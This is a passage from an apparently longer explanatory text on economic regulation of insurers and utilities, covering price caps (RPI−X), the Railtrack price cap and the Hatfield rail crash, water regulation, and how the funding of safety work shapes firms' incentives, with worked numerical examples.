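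An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $72 in claims has to refund $8, which leaves $20 for administration and profit. If its claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and still has $20. Within that range customers bear the whole increase, so b is zero. The insurer gains nothing by bargaining with hospitals over prices or questioning doubtful bills, and it can save money by doing neither.

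Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, tested whether insurers responded this way. Using data from 2005 to 2013, they compared insurers that had usually fallen below the threshold before the law with insurers that had already met it. In the individual market, claims at the first set of insurers rose about 7% more than past trends and the other insurers' experience would predict. The increase grew from about 5% in 2011 to 11% in 2013. For insurance bought through groups, they estimated a 2% increase, but this figure is imprecise.

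Legislators had hoped the rule would lower premiums. Premiums may have dipped in the first year, but the study found no lasting reduction. Insurers could have met the threshold by relabelling administrative costs as medical ones, but their administrative spending changed too little for this to explain the rise in claims.

Other parts of the law, such as the extension of family cover to children up to age 26, took effect at about the same time and might have affected the two groups of insurers differently. But claims rose more at insurers that had been further below the threshold, as one would expect if the rule caused the increase.

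The extra claims were not necessarily waste. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs. Some may have gone to doctors and hospitals as higher prices. Cicala and colleagues do not say whether the public was better or worse off overall.

A utility has less to gain from higher operating costs than these insurers do. An insurer at the 80% threshold, with $80 of claims and $100 of premiums, can keep more than $20 only if its claims grow too. If claims rise to $88 and premiums to $110, it may keep $22. A utility's commission can also reject an imprudent cost, but the insurers' regulator had no such power over claims.

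## Capping prices instead of profits

American health insurers let claims grow because the law tied how much they could keep to how much they spent. A price cap removes that link for a few years. The regulator limits prices with a formula that doesn't adjust to the firm's actual costs during that time, so the firm keeps any profit and bears any loss.

The best-known version comes from the sale of British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. In 1982 the Department of Industry wanted to set BT a maximum and a minimum rate of return. Alan Walters, the Prime Minister's economic adviser, cited the American experience against this and proposed a levy on profits, linked to output, instead. Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls that the minister asked him to evaluate the two schemes and that he recommended neither. With little time left, he borrowed a clause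 from a planned BT bond, under which BT was to keep its price increases at least two percentage points below inflation. His report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications’ Profitability* (1983), turned this into a general rule:

permitted price increase = RPI − X

RPI is the Retail Price Index, then Britain's standard measure of inflation, and X is a number the authorities fix in advance. Littlechild meant the cap to cover services such as local calls and line rentals, where BT would not face competition soon, and to restrain prices until rivals arrived.

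### Five years under a cap

The earlier firm sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours at 12 cents, and its costs, including a fair return to investors, are $2,400 million. Inflation is 3% and X is 2%, so the firm may raise its prices by 1% a year. If its costs also rise by 1% a year, it earns exactly that return. Suppose instead that it cuts costs faster than the regulator assumed when setting X, so that they fall by 1% a year despite inflation.

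| Year | Highest price (cents) | Revenue | Costs | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.12 | $2,424 million | $2,376 million | $48 million |
| 2 | 12.24 | $2,448 million | $2,352 million | $96 million |
| 3 | 12.36 | $2,473 million | $2,329 million | $144 million |
| 4 | 12.49 | $2,497 million | $2,305 million | $192 million |
| 5 | 12.61 | $2,522 million | $2,282 million | $240 million |

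The firm keeps $720 million over the five years. If its costs instead rose by 2% a year, it would lose $24 million in the first year and $127 million in the fifth.

The regulator then reviews the cap. If it cuts the price at once to the firm's new costs, customers pay 11.41 cents, about 9.5% less than in year 5. It can instead close the gap in five equal yearly steps, which British regulators call a glide path. The firm then keeps another $480 million, and customers wait longer for the full price cut.

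A price cap fixes the length of the regulatory lag. An American utility can usually ask for a new rate case when its costs rise, whereas the cap is meant to hold for the whole period. The formula already allows for general inflation, so the firm has less need to ask.

Choosing X is hard. Raising it by one percentage point would cost the firm in the example about $365 million over the five years. Shortly after Littlechild reported, an MP objected in the House of Commons that the formula assumed that BT was already reasonably efficient and that equipment would not get much cheaper, according to Hansard (1983). If he was right, BT could make large profits without any special effort. The Treasury wanted an X of 3% to 5%, and perhaps as much as 7.5%, while BT wanted zero or at most 1%. They took about 15 months to agree on 3%.

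Later caps allowed for costs that firms could not control or avoid. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* describes British Gas's formula as RPI − X + Y, where Y passed the cost of buying gas on to customers. Gas was nearly half of the company's costs, and customers benefited when it became cheaper, but a full pass-through leaves a company little reason to bargain with its suppliers. The National Audit Office (2002) explains that the formula for water companies became RPI ± K because they had to invest heavily. At first, all ten regional companies could raise prices faster than inflation.

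A cap on prices also rewards a firm for selling more. If sales in the example fall by 2%, revenue falls by about $48 million, but the cost of a network of pipes or wires hardly changes. A revenue cap limits the firm's total revenue instead. When customers use less, the firm is allowed to raise the price per unit to collect the same total, so it has no reason to discourage them from saving water or electricity.

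### How the asset base comes back

Regulators using a price cap still have to set a starting price for each new period. BT's regulator told Littlechild that he had looked for an X that would leave the company earning no more than its investors required at the end of the next period. Littlechild, who became the electricity regulator in 1989, did much the same for the National Grid in 1992. He forecast its operating costs, added depreciation and a return on old and new capital, and chose the X at which revenue would just cover the total. That total is the revenue requirement from rate-of-return regulation, calculated from four years of forecasts instead of a test year, and X determines little more than how prices move over the period.

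The Averch–Johnson effect can return when regulators base the next price cap partly on a firm's asset base, because a firm that builds more in one period can then collect more in the next.

The firm also has a reason to exaggerate its investment plans. If the regulator allows for $500 million of new plant and the firm builds only $400 million, customers pay about $12 million a year (an 8% return plus depreciation over 25 years) for plant that was never built. Littlechild found in 1995 that three of the 12 regional electricity companies had invested significantly less than they had told him to expect a year or so earlier. He cut their prices by another one or two percentage points.

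Valuing the old assets is also a problem for the regulator. Littlechild started from what investors had paid when the electricity companies were sold, and in August 1994 he proposed raising that figure by 50%. In July 1995 he cut the increase to 15%, which was worth about £1 billion to customers. Starting from what investors paid raises the same circularity problem as the Hope case.

Between those two dates the companies' share prices had risen, and newspapers concluded that Littlechild had been too lenient. The revised caps took a further 10% to 13% off most companies' prices in the second year, then required prices to fall by 3% a year after inflation instead of 2%. He had earlier refused to reopen the companies' first caps, because doing so would discourage them from looking for savings. In the example, a firm that expects the regulator to take away its extra profit after two years can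 count on only $144 million of the $720 million.

*The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom* (Beesley and Littlechild, 1989) concluded that the British system differed significantly from American rate-of-return regulation. That was a fair description of the first caps, which ministers and companies had bargained over, but it fits the later ones less well. Littlechild now says that he was trying to apply incentive regulation against "an overwhelming media demand for rate-of-return regulation", and that he had underestimated how hard it was to set an X unrelated to the rate of return.

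A regulator could strengthen the incentive by reviewing prices less often. With eight years between reviews, a firm would keep 46% of the value of a permanent saving, compared with 32% for the five-year gap in the earlier example. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried eight-year price controls from 2013. According to the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), a review of water regulation in England and Wales, Ofgem had set cost allowances too generously and had too little room to correct them midway. The public spending watchdog put the extra cost to customers at £800 million, and Ofgem went back to five-year controls.

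### One allowance for all spending

Until 2014 the water regulator, Ofwat, set separate allowances for operating costs and capital. It came to believe this made companies favour "pouring concrete" over cheaper operational solutions, because concrete added to the asset base. In its 2014 review, it replaced the two allowances with one for total spending, which British regulators call totex.

Suppose a company can stop a sewer from overflowing by building a £100 million storage tank or by spending £90 million on clearing and managing the existing sewers. The company's cost of capital is 8% and its allowed return is 9%. If the regulator repays the cost of whichever option the company chooses, the owners gain £7.2 million over 25 years from the tank and nothing from clearing and managing the sewers, so they prefer the tank even though it costs more.

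Now suppose the regulator sets a single allowance of £100 million and decides in advance that 40% of whatever the company spends will enter the asset base. The tank adds £40 million to the base, which is worth £2.9 million to the owners, and the operational work adds £36 million, worth £2.6 million. Choosing the operational work, which is £10 million cheaper, loses the owners only £0.3 million. If they may keep half of the saving, they gain £5 million.

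The single allowance works only if the company can't increase its asset base by changing what it buys. Letting companies choose the cheaper solution also lets them put off repairs. The Independent Water Commission heard that companies could spend money Ofwat had implicitly meant for maintenance on improvements that add to the asset base, or on dividends.

### Why a capped firm may cut quality

A firm under a price cap gains as much from a dollar saved through worse service as from a dollar saved through better management. The economist Michael Spence set out the problem in 1975. Let p be the capped price, m the cost of supplying one more unit, Δx the extra sales that a small improvement in quality brings, and k the cost of the improvement. The firm gains:

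(p − m)Δx − k

Existing customers also benefit. Call the value of the improvement to them B, so that the gain to the firm and its customers together is:

(p − m)Δx + B − k

The firm ignores B because it cannot charge for it, so it stops improving quality too early. A monopoly free to set its own price could recover some of B by charging more, but it could still choose the wrong quality because it would base its choice on what its least committed customers would pay.

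The problem is worst for a necessity, where Δx is close to zero. Say a power company with a million household customers spends $10 million a year trimming trees near its lines. The trimming prevents outages that would cost each household $30 a year, and it brings the company $0.5 million of profit on extra sales. If the company stops trimming, it gains $9.5 million a year and its customers lose $30 million. At the next review, a regulator who looks only at the accounts will count the lower spending as efficiency and lower prices to match, so each household will pay $10 less a year for service worth $30 less.

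Spence pointed out that a regulated return on capital can help here if quality requires capital. If the company can bury its lines for $100 million and earn 9% on money that costs it 8%, its owners gain $7.2 million and customers get fewer outages. The Averch–Johnson effect then offsets the tendency to provide too little quality. But the return doesn't encourage tree trimming, which is mostly labour, and it could lead the company to bury lines where trimming would have been enough.

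### Outages, telephones and nuclear reactors

Evidence from electricity networks fits this argument. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) found that outages at American utilities lasted longer under incentive regulation, but not where the regulator had also set quality standards. States choose their own rules, so those that added standards may have watched their utilities more closely in other ways too.

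The record for telephones is less clear. David Sappington's reviews of research on American telephone companies found that some measures of service improved under incentive regulation and others got worse. In Britain, Foreman-Peck's *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom* reports that public concern about BT's service peaked in 1987, three years after its sale. Fewer customers called BT efficient then than in 1983, when eight in ten did. Customers' opinions are a weak measure of service, since customers may expect more from a private company. New equipment can also improve service while lowering costs, which would hide any harm from the cap.

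By contrast, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after American utilities sold the nuclear reactors whose output Davis and Wolfram studied. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at those the utilities kept. Her summary for LSE (2014) lists fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Such events are rare, so the estimates are noisy, though the results held up across several versions of the analysis.

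A later reply, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputes the size of the improvement, but only for initiating events. It corrects problems with the data and methods in this line of research and finds a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect is not significant when the sample includes only the years before 2008 or leaves out 2008 and 2009. An improvement that depends on two years of data is hard to attribute to the sales. The evidence is better for the claim in the title of Hausman's 2014 summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*.

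Even that weaker result differs from the one for power outages, probably because a reactor failure costs its owner far more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that shuts down for ten days loses about $14 million of sales at $60 per megawatt-hour. An earlier version of *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2011) reports the argument that owners would work hard to avoid such shutdowns. A distribution company that leaves 10,000 homes without power for four hours loses less than $6,000 of sales at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even without a safety rule, the reactor's owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent malfunctions, whereas the distribution company has almost none.

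The reactors also remained under a federal safety regulator whatever happened to their prices, and the sales changed their managers as well as their incentives. The owner's interest in output protects the public only from faults that stop the plant. Some parts wear for years without interrupting operations, as the rails did before the Hatfield train crash of 2000, when Railtrack, Britain's privatised track company, was responsible for them. Postponing work on such parts saves money immediately. A few years of data on fires and shutdowns also cannot show whether a very rare, catastrophic accident has become more likely.

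### The 2025 verdict on water

Water pipes also wear slowly, and England and Wales have capped water companies' prices or revenues since 1989. The Independent Water Commission reported on the results in July 2025. Sir Jon Cunliffe, who led it, said in his *Speech on the Independent Water Commission final report* that investment and efficiency grew in the early decades. Leakage in England has fallen by 41% since privatisation, with much of the improvement in the 1990s. Performance then levelled off, and for much of the past 20 years the regulator, Ofwat, was encouraged to regulate lightly and keep bills down.

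Part of the trouble is that Ofwat estimates maintenance costs mainly by looking at what companies have spent in the past and comparing them with one another. If the industry needs £100 million of pipe replacement a year but spends only £80 million, a model based on past spending will put the cost at £80 million, and the next allowance will repeat the shortfall. Companies told the Commission that the drive for efficiency had led them to "sweat" their assets instead of maintaining them. In 2024 Ofwat added some forecasts of maintenance needs to its calculations.

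Ofwat had an earlier warning in 2008, when it made companies revalue all their assets. It expected depreciation costs to fall, but the new figures implied a significant increase, which would have pushed up bills. Ofwat was not satisfied with the companies' evidence, so it adjusted the charges for only some of them. After its 2009 review it stopped requiring such valuations. Scotland, which did move to funding based on replacement cost, found that planned investment had been meeting only 40% of its needs.

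Ofwat replies that customers need not repay capital at the rate the pipes wear out, since a sound company can borrow or raise money from shareholders to cover the gap. It also says it rejected no scheme as unaffordable in its 2019 review. The companies counter that they had learned not to ask for the money. In 2024 Ofwat penalised Thames Water £141 million because it judged that the company's business plan sought more money for maintenance without enough evidence. Thames had the worst asset health in the industry by Ofwat's measures.

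Companies could also keep some of the money they did not spend, and regulators did not routinely check that companies had delivered individual projects. Since the 2024 review, companies must return money for certain projects they fail to deliver, but this rule covers only about 38% of total spending, most of it for new investment.

The Commission concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on economic models and had not monitored the companies' infrastructure or finances closely enough. It also held the companies partly responsible. The effect of price caps is hard to isolate from its account, because much of the evidence about low allowances came from companies that would gain from higher ones, and some owners had made financial decisions that damaged their companies while Ofwat lacked the powers to stop them. Still, without regular asset valuations and inspections, it was hard for anyone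 to tell a real saving from a postponed repair.

Customers are now paying for the industry to catch up on investment. The 2024 review allowed it to spend £104 billion over five years, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The BBC's *Water bill rises needed to fix investment, report says* reported that bills were expected to rise by 30% by 2030.

The Commission would keep the five-year price reviews but add supervisors who know each company, and give the supervisors' evidence about as much weight as the models. It also wants companies to map and assess the condition of their pipes and treatment works. On the day the Commission reported, the government confirmed that it would abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025).

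## Railtrack's price cap and its track maintenance before the Hatfield crash

Railtrack took over the track, bridges, stations and signals of Britain's national railway from the state-owned British Rail in 1994, and the government sold the company to investors in 1996. On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack's charges were capped at the time, which makes the crash an obvious case to cite against price caps, but much else had also gone wrong, so the cap's role is hard to judge.

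### How Railtrack earned its money

Train operators paid Railtrack £2.3 billion in access charges in 1998–99, about 90% of its income, according to the National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000). Taxpayers indirectly covered much of this through £1.5 billion in subsidies to the operators. The rail regulator had set the charges in 1995 for the years to 2001. As under the RPI − X caps on other British utilities, Railtrack could keep what it saved until the next review.

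Railtrack paid contractors fixed prices to inspect and repair the track. Balfour Beatty had the contract for the line through Hatfield. A contractor on a fixed price also gains by doing less work, so both companies could profit from leaving a rail unrepaired.

Under contracts that the regulator approved in 1995, train operators also paid Railtrack a bonus if it caused less delay than in 1995–96, and Railtrack paid a penalty if it caused more. It earned a bonus in each of the next three years, including £25 million in 1998–99. But it cut passenger delays by only 2% that year, against a target of 7.5%. The regulator told it to cut them by 12.7% the following year or pay £4 million for every percentage point it fell short. In March 2000 Railtrack expected to cut them by 10%, which implied a fine of about £11 million.

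In a hypothetical example, replacing a worn rail costs £200,000, and closing the line for the work costs another £100,000 in delay payments. At an 8% cost of capital, Railtrack saves £24,000 by waiting a year. It can save much more by waiting until after the next price review, because if the regulator has already allowed £200,000 for the rail and then allows for it again, the operators pay for the replacement twice and Railtrack keeps the first payment.

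Railtrack could also slow the trains down until it replaced the rail. If 200 trains a day each lost a minute, and each minute cost Railtrack £20 in delay payments, the restriction would cost about £120,000 a month, so the company would want to replace the rail quickly. If it let trains run at full speed, the rail would cost it nothing until it broke. Delay payments therefore encourage a company to make repairs quickly once it has imposed a speed restriction, but discourage it from imposing one.

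### Fewer delays and more broken rails

By the measures that affected its bonuses, Railtrack was improving. The National Audit Office's figures for the rails themselves were less reassuring.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Delays caused by maintenance and renewal problems (1995–96 = 100) | 100 | 74 in 1999–2000 |
| Passenger trains cancelled for the same reason | 41,500 in 1995–96 | 20,500 in 1998–99 |
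| Track in satisfactory condition or better | 90% in 1994 | 87% in 1996, 89% in 1998 |
| Broken rails | 750 in 1995–96 | 937 in 1998–99 |

The number of broken rails was still only 755 in 1997–98, according to Morse's presentation for the rail industry's safety body, *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation*. Almost the whole increase therefore came in 1998–99, the year Railtrack collected its £25 million bonus. The Independent reported that the number fell in 1999–2000 but stayed much higher than in 1997–98.

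Railtrack blamed the rise in broken rails on growth in freight traffic. This explanation had some merit, since freight had grown by 35% and passenger traffic by 27% since 1995–96, roughly matching or exceeding the rise in broken rails. But steady traffic growth would not by itself explain a 24% jump in breaks in one year. The total of 750 breaks a year was not unusual, however. Morse gives that as the average for 1970 to 2010, mostly under state ownership, and 150 as the average for the following decade. British Rail had left Railtrack a network on which rails broke far more often than they needed to.

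Railtrack's head of track warned in 1999 that poor maintenance was a key reason for the increase. He wrote that the balance between commercial pressures and safety was "overwhelmingly towards the commercial". The same year, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated railway safety, ordered Railtrack to replace track in the Severn Tunnel and slow trains there until it had done so.

The rail regulator's office, which was responsible for enforcing Railtrack's licence, did nothing about the decline in track condition until 1998. It then agreed with Railtrack that the company would restore the track to its 1994 condition by 2000 or 2001, depending on the work needed. In August 1999 it told Railtrack to reduce the number of broken rails significantly and asked for detailed information on their causes.

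In June 2000 the regulator, Tom Winsor, wrote to Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, about the increase in broken rails. In a further letter, he said he was not satisfied that Railtrack was taking all appropriate steps to comply with its licence. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), Winsor regarded the excessive number of broken rails in the two latest years as prima facie evidence of a breach, and he and the Health and Safety Executive commissioned an independent report.

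### The crash and the end of Railtrack

The train left London for Leeds at midday and derailed at about 115 mph on a curve south of Hatfield. The buffet car hit two of the structures that hold up the overhead wires, and that impact caused the four deaths. More than 70 people were injured. The official investigation's final report of 2006, quoted in Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, found that the outer rail had broken into fragments because it already contained many fatigue cracks.

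Engineers call this kind of damage rolling contact fatigue. Wheels press on a small patch of steel and push it along the rail, and after enough trains have passed, cracks start near the surface. They grow slowly at first, then faster once they reach the core. British Rail's research centre studied the problem in the 1970s, and a letter in December 1999 warned that Railtrack's specification did not guard against it adequately.

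4NI's *Hatfield rail crash fine reduced* (2006) reports that the defect in this particular rail had been identified 21 months before the crash, and that a replacement rail had been lying beside the track for six months.

Railtrack then had to find out how many other rails were cracked. It slowed trains across the network, in places to 20 mph. Morse puts the cost of compensation and other consequences at £733 million, enough to turn a profit of £199 million into a loss of £534 million. In October 2001 the government put Railtrack into administration, a British procedure for insolvent companies. Heavy overspending on modernising the West Coast Main Line was another reason. Network Rail, a company limited by guarantee with no shareholders, took over the network.

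Costs were slow to settle after the crash. Network Rail (2004) agreed with auditors that infrastructure costs had risen steeply while Railtrack was still in charge. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, found that productivity after Hatfield was at its lowest in four decades, and suggested that an excessive focus on safety might partly explain this. Kemp concludes nearly the opposite, that the privatised railway had never had enough money for maintenance. He points out that Network Rail replaced and ground rails more intensively than either of its predecessors, at the cost of a 200% increase in subsidy.

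Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and a jury found Network Rail, as Railtrack's successor, guilty of another. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against managers. He fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million, which the Court of Appeal later cut to £7.5 million. After the appeal, the two fines totalled £11 million, a small fraction of the £733 million.

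### Whether the price cap caused the crash

Railtrack as a whole was spending at least as much as its charges were meant to cover, which is evidence against the idea that the price cap caused the crash by making the company save money. The government's 1996 sale prospectus implied that Railtrack would spend £10.5 billion on maintenance and renewal between 1995 and 2001. The regulator worried at first that Railtrack was spending less than this, but by March 2000 Railtrack expected to spend about £750 million more. Spending on renewing and enhancing the network was at its highest for many years. Railtrack's 1999 plan also raised its ten-year forecast for maintenance by 15% and for renewals by 28%, according to Railway Gazette.

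These figures weaken the simple story but do not refute it. They combine rails with signals, bridges and stations, so Railtrack could have overspent in total and still neglected its rails. Some of the £750 million was still to come. A forecast made when Railtrack was for sale is also a poor guide to what the track needed, particularly if Kemp is right that the whole business model was unrealistic.

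Railtrack also had a great deal to lose from a crash. In the earlier illustration, it saves £24,000 by leaving a worn rail in place for another year. With a disaster costing £733 million, waiting is profitable only if the chance of the rail causing one is below about 1 in 30,000. Well-informed shareholders would hardly have taken that risk with a rail already known to be cracked. The incentive to wait therefore explains the crash only if the people making the decision badly underestimated the danger.

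There is good evidence that the price cap affected how Railtrack maintained its track. Railtrack's Project Destiny strategy was to replace assets when their condition required it instead of at a fixed age. This can save money without reducing safety, but only if the company knows what condition its assets are in. Morse points out that Railtrack lacked the database it needed, and the regulator had raised much the same concern before the crash. The price cap gave Railtrack a reason to adopt the strategy early, even though its poor records made doing so dangerous.

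Missing records can't be the whole explanation, however, because the faulty rail at Hatfield was on record and still hadn't been replaced. The official investigation blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. The Evatt Foundation, in an essay on the privatised railway, says that the rail was due to be replaced a month after the crash, and would probably have been replaced much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had agreed on a time to do the work during the busy summer.

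That failure involves both the split between the companies and the cost of closing the line. Under a single owner, an engineer would still have had to persuade someone to delay the summer's trains. Corbett told MPs afterwards that "there is a conflict between performance and safety". The Health and Safety Executive had already warned Railtrack not to cut delays by reducing safety margins. The delay regime is the part of the payment system most directly connected to this rail, since nobody slowed the trains over it either. No document described here shows a manager rejecting a speed restriction because of the payments, so the connection is an inference.

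Weak engineering management at Railtrack made the danger harder to recognise. Most of British Rail's expertise had gone to contractors. One Railtrack manager responsible for checking compliance told investigators that a discussion of track work was too technical for him to follow. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, said he had no knowledge of railway engineering or safety. Such managers could check that Balfour Beatty had completed its paperwork, but they could not judge whether a cracked rail was safe to leave in use for several more months.

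Kemp adds that the trains had changed. The Hatfield express's locomotive could pull more than twice as hard as the earlier model, and its coaches had much stiffer suspension, which increases the forces on a curve. No single organisation was responsible for how wheels and rails affected each other. Kemp discloses that he was engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive, so he has an interest in blaming the industry's structure more than its maintenance. But he partly implicates the locomotive too, and concedes that British Rail had not specified trains with this kind of fatigue in mind either.

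The regulator could have limited the harm from all these weaknesses. But he was still gathering evidence on broken rails when the crash happened, fourteen months after his office's warning of August 1999. For delays, he had already set a numerical target and a penalty for missing it. Firmer enforcement might have worked, as the order in the Severn Tunnel suggests, though an order to cut the national number of broken rails would not necessarily have led Railtrack to fix the track at Hatfield first.

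The price cap probably contributed to the crash by rewarding Railtrack for delaying track renewal, and the punctuality payments probably contributed more. Both would have been less dangerous if Railtrack had employed engineers who understood the cracks and had the authority to close the line. A state-owned railway with a tight budget could have made the same mistake.

### Accident rates after privatisation

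Fatal accidents did not become more common across the railway as a whole after privatisation. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) used records of nearly all fatal accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accidents per train-kilometre had been falling for decades under British Rail, so he extended that trend past 1994. In every class of accident he examined, the privatised railway had fewer accidents than the trend predicted.

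Evans counts nine fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1994 and 2003, compared with an expected 10.8. With so few accidents, the margin of error runs from about 12 fewer than expected to about 8 more. There is no sign that these accidents became more frequent, but there were too few to detect a moderate deterioration. The evidence is much stronger for personal accidents, such as trains striking people. There were 209 fatal accidents of this kind, compared with the 319 predicted by the trend, but they have little to do with the condition of the rails.

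Deaths in train accidents were higher than expected because 31 people died in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans saw no reason to attribute the collision's severity to privatisation. In 2002 and 2003, a new system came into use that automatically brakes trains approaching a red signal too fast. Such improvements can reduce the total number of accidents even while the track gets worse.

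Hundreds of rails broke each year and fatal train accidents happened about once a year, so almost all the breaks did no serious harm. Counting accidents is therefore a slow way to learn what condition the track is in. The rarity of serious harm may also help explain why managers tolerated so many breaks.

In *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (BBC News, 2007), Evans said it was "perfectly plausible" that these particular crashes would not have happened without privatisation, even though there were fewer crashes overall than he would have expected. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar replied that nobody can know whether British Rail's improvement would have sped up or slowed down. Evans's comparison is good evidence against the claim that privatisation made the railway much more dangerous overall. But it does not isolate the effect of the price cap, because the cap arrived together with new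 owners, new contractors and new safety rules, and applied to the whole network at once.

### What the regulator could have checked

The regulator concentrated on comparing Railtrack's spending with its allowance, because this was the easiest thing to check and he had no better measure. Total spending looked adequate. He would have learned more by comparing spending on rails alone with a separate allowance for rails. Even that comparison can mislead, because a company that pays too much for each mile of new rail can spend its whole allowance and replace too little.

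The regulator therefore also needed to count the miles of track replaced. A network with 20,000 miles of track whose rails last 40 years has to renew about 500 miles a year on average. If the company renews only 300, it is assuming that its rails will last 67 years, and the regulator can ask why. But when the regulator set the charges in 1995, his office neither specified nor agreed what work the charges would pay for. It expected Railtrack to replace old assets with their modern equivalents. It then had trouble deciding whether a better replacement counted as renewal, which the charges already covered, or as an enhancement, for which Railtrack could charge extra.

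Condition is the hardest of the three to measure, but data on it would have helped most at Hatfield. The National Audit Office found that Railtrack and its contractors kept local records but, for many assets, had no effective way to combine them nationally. A full database would have taken years, but a list of every rail that inspectors had marked for replacement, with the date and any speed restriction, would have been much quicker to compile. The Hatfield rail would have been on that list for 21 months, with trains still running over it at 115 mph.

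The regulator would also have needed someone independent to inspect a sample of the track, since a company can shorten such a list by marking fewer rails. In 1999 his office proposed copying the water industry, where companies had to employ independent "reporters" to verify the information they gave their regulator, although reporters can check only the figures the regulator asks for.

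## Paying for required safety work through customers' bills

The regulator set Railtrack's charges without agreeing what work they would fund. Even a commission that agrees on the work beforehand can arrange the funding badly. When a safety authority orders a gas company to test its pipes, or an electricity company to prevent fires, the commission has to decide who pays, when they pay, and whether the company earns a return on the money. Those decisions affect which safety work the company does willingly and which it puts off.

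### Five ways to treat the cost

Commissions have five main choices, and they can use several at once for different parts of the same programme.

| Treatment | How the company gets its money | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | Prices include a yearly allowance, fixed until the next rate case | Spending less than the allowance, through efficiency or neglect |
| Rate base | Customers pay depreciation and a return | Large, long-lived equipment |
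| Cost tracker | A separate charge follows actual spending between rate cases | Doing the work promptly, at almost any cost |
| Ring-fenced account | Prices include an allowance, but unspent money goes back to customers | Spending the whole allowance, usefully or not |
| Shareholders pay | The company recovers nothing | Staying out of trouble beforehand, but delaying the work afterwards |

Suppose a gas company could make an old pipeline equally safe in two ways (the figures are invented). It could replace the worst sections for $300 million with new ones that last 30 years, or it could spend $20 million a year on close inspection and small repairs. The allowed return is 10% and the cost of capital is 7%. In the first year, the company would earn a return of $30 million on the replacement. Investors require $21 million of that, and the other $9 million is extra profit for shareholders. Over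 30 years, the extra profit is worth about $75 million on the day of the investment. With inspection and repairs, the company would recover its costs but earn no profit.

The inspections are the better choice for customers because thirty years of them would cost $248 million in present value, while the replacement would cost $375 million, including the extra profit. But the company's owners would be $75 million better off with the replacement.

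If customers are paying for $20 million of inspections a year and the company spends only $15 million, it keeps the $5 million difference each year until the next rate case. If a pipe then decays and needs replacing, the company earns a return on the new one. The company therefore has an incentive to buy too much safety equipment and do too little routine safety work.

A ring-fenced account removes the $5 million gain, because the company has to hand back whatever it doesn't spend. But the company then gains nothing by finding a cheaper way to inspect, and towards the end of the year it may charge ordinary repairs to the account to use up the money. If the inspections cost $23 million, it has to cover the last $3 million itself, so it may stop at $20 million. A tracker would repay the full $23 million, even if a careful manager could have done the work for $18 million. Under both devices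 the company is repaid according to what it spends, so a commission that wants to pay for safety itself has to measure results.

### The utilities' case for assured recovery

Utilities argue that they have no choice about required safety work, and so shouldn't lose money by doing it promptly. The pipeline example supports this argument. Suppose the company replaces the pipe just after a rate case, and its prices include nothing for the new pipe until the next case three years later. The company forgoes $40 million in the first year ($30 million of return and $10 million of depreciation), $39 million in the second and $38 million in the third. Those losses are worth about $102 million today, more than the $75 million the owners would otherwise gain. The company would do better financially by waiting until shortly before the next case to replace the pipe. A tracker that starts charging customers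 when the new pipe enters service removes this reason to wait.

Consumer advocates can answer that a tracker raises prices for one cost and ignores others that have fallen. The electricity company with the $10 billion rate base, for instance, needs $32 million less return each year as its plant depreciates, so between rate cases customers may already be paying for part of the new safety work. This is a good argument for looking at all the company's costs before granting a tracker, but it is weaker when the required work is very large or unexpected.

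### Pollution controls at coal plants

Some of the best evidence on how cost recovery affects protective spending comes from air pollution regulation. In the early 2000s, a federal programme required power plants in 19 eastern states to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form the ozone in smog. A plant could install pollution controls, buy permits from cleaner plants, or run less in the smog season. Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, found that plants in states with restructured electricity markets were less likely than regulated or publicly owned plants to choose capital-intensive controls.

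An earlier conference version, Fowlie's *Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (2005), compares coal-fired units in 12 states that had passed laws to restructure their electricity industries by 1999 with units in seven states that had decided against it by 2000. The most capital-intensive equipment, selective catalytic reduction, removes up to 90% of a plant's nitrogen oxides, and a major retrofit can cost more than $50 million per generating unit. Changes to the burners cost less but remove only 15% to 50%. Fowlie used engineering software to estimate the cost of each option at 588 units, then worked out how heavily plant managers had weighed capital and running costs. Among units of the same age, those in restructured markets were more reluctant to take on capital costs. The equipment would have cost about the same in both groups of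 states, so its price does not explain the difference.

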